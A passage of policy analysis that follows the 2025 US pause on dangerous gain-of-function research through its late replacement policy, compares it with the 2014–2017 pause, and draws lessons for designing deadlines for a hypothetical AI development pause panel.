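The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, 321 days late, and the government published it on 28 July. The pause stayed in force in the meantime because, as the hostile commentary *Gain-of-Function Is Back* (Renz, 2026) points out, the order suspended the research until the new policy was ready, not until a fixed date. In effect, the drafters had chosen to let the pause continue past a missed deadline, whether or not they expected the office to miss it.

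The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, and other agencies paused projects that might fall under the order, according to the campaigning outlet tdefender (2026) in *Trump Bans Most But Not All 'Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research'*. *Nature* reported in the summer of 2025 that the NIH had suspended dozens of studies. The order set no penalty for the office that missed its deadline, so the burden of the delay presumably fell on the laboratories, which had staff to pay and experiments to abandon. A biologist can't always save infected animals or living cultures for later, as a developer can with a half-trained model.

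The new policy bans federal funding for research classed as dangerous, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). Borderline projects may still get money after a review by their institution, the government and an independent body. Some paused work therefore faced something like a confirmed halt, while other work faced a second review.

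Agencies had up to 120 more days to issue guidance, and CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported a planned start of mid-November 2026, more than 18 months after the order. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories could weaken the country's response to outbreaks. While the pause persisted, researchers had waited more than 14 months to see the rules that would decide their cases.

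An earlier pause had no fixed end date. In October 2014 the government stopped funding certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and it lifted that pause in December 2017, after 38 months. The second pause, which had a deadline, produced a policy in less than half that time. This is weak evidence that the deadline made the difference, because the two pauses took place under different presidents and defined the research differently.

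Of this evidence, the 2025 pause is closest to an AI pause in how it began, because officials stopped work over what it might lead to, without first making a finding against each project. But the affected laboratories had less power than an AI company. Anthropic, for example, had its models back within 18 days of the Commerce Department's order. A leading developer would probably put far more pressure on a late panel than scattered research groups could put on the White House.

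The White House office was also writing a general policy, which is slower than judging one project under settled rules. An AI panel might have to do both in its first cases, because it would have to decide what counts as dangerous before it could judge a particular run. Drafters could reduce the risk of a missed deadline by requiring the panel to publish its test for danger before anyone can order a pause, and by allowing a longer first deadline when the panel has never reviewed that kind of warning sign.
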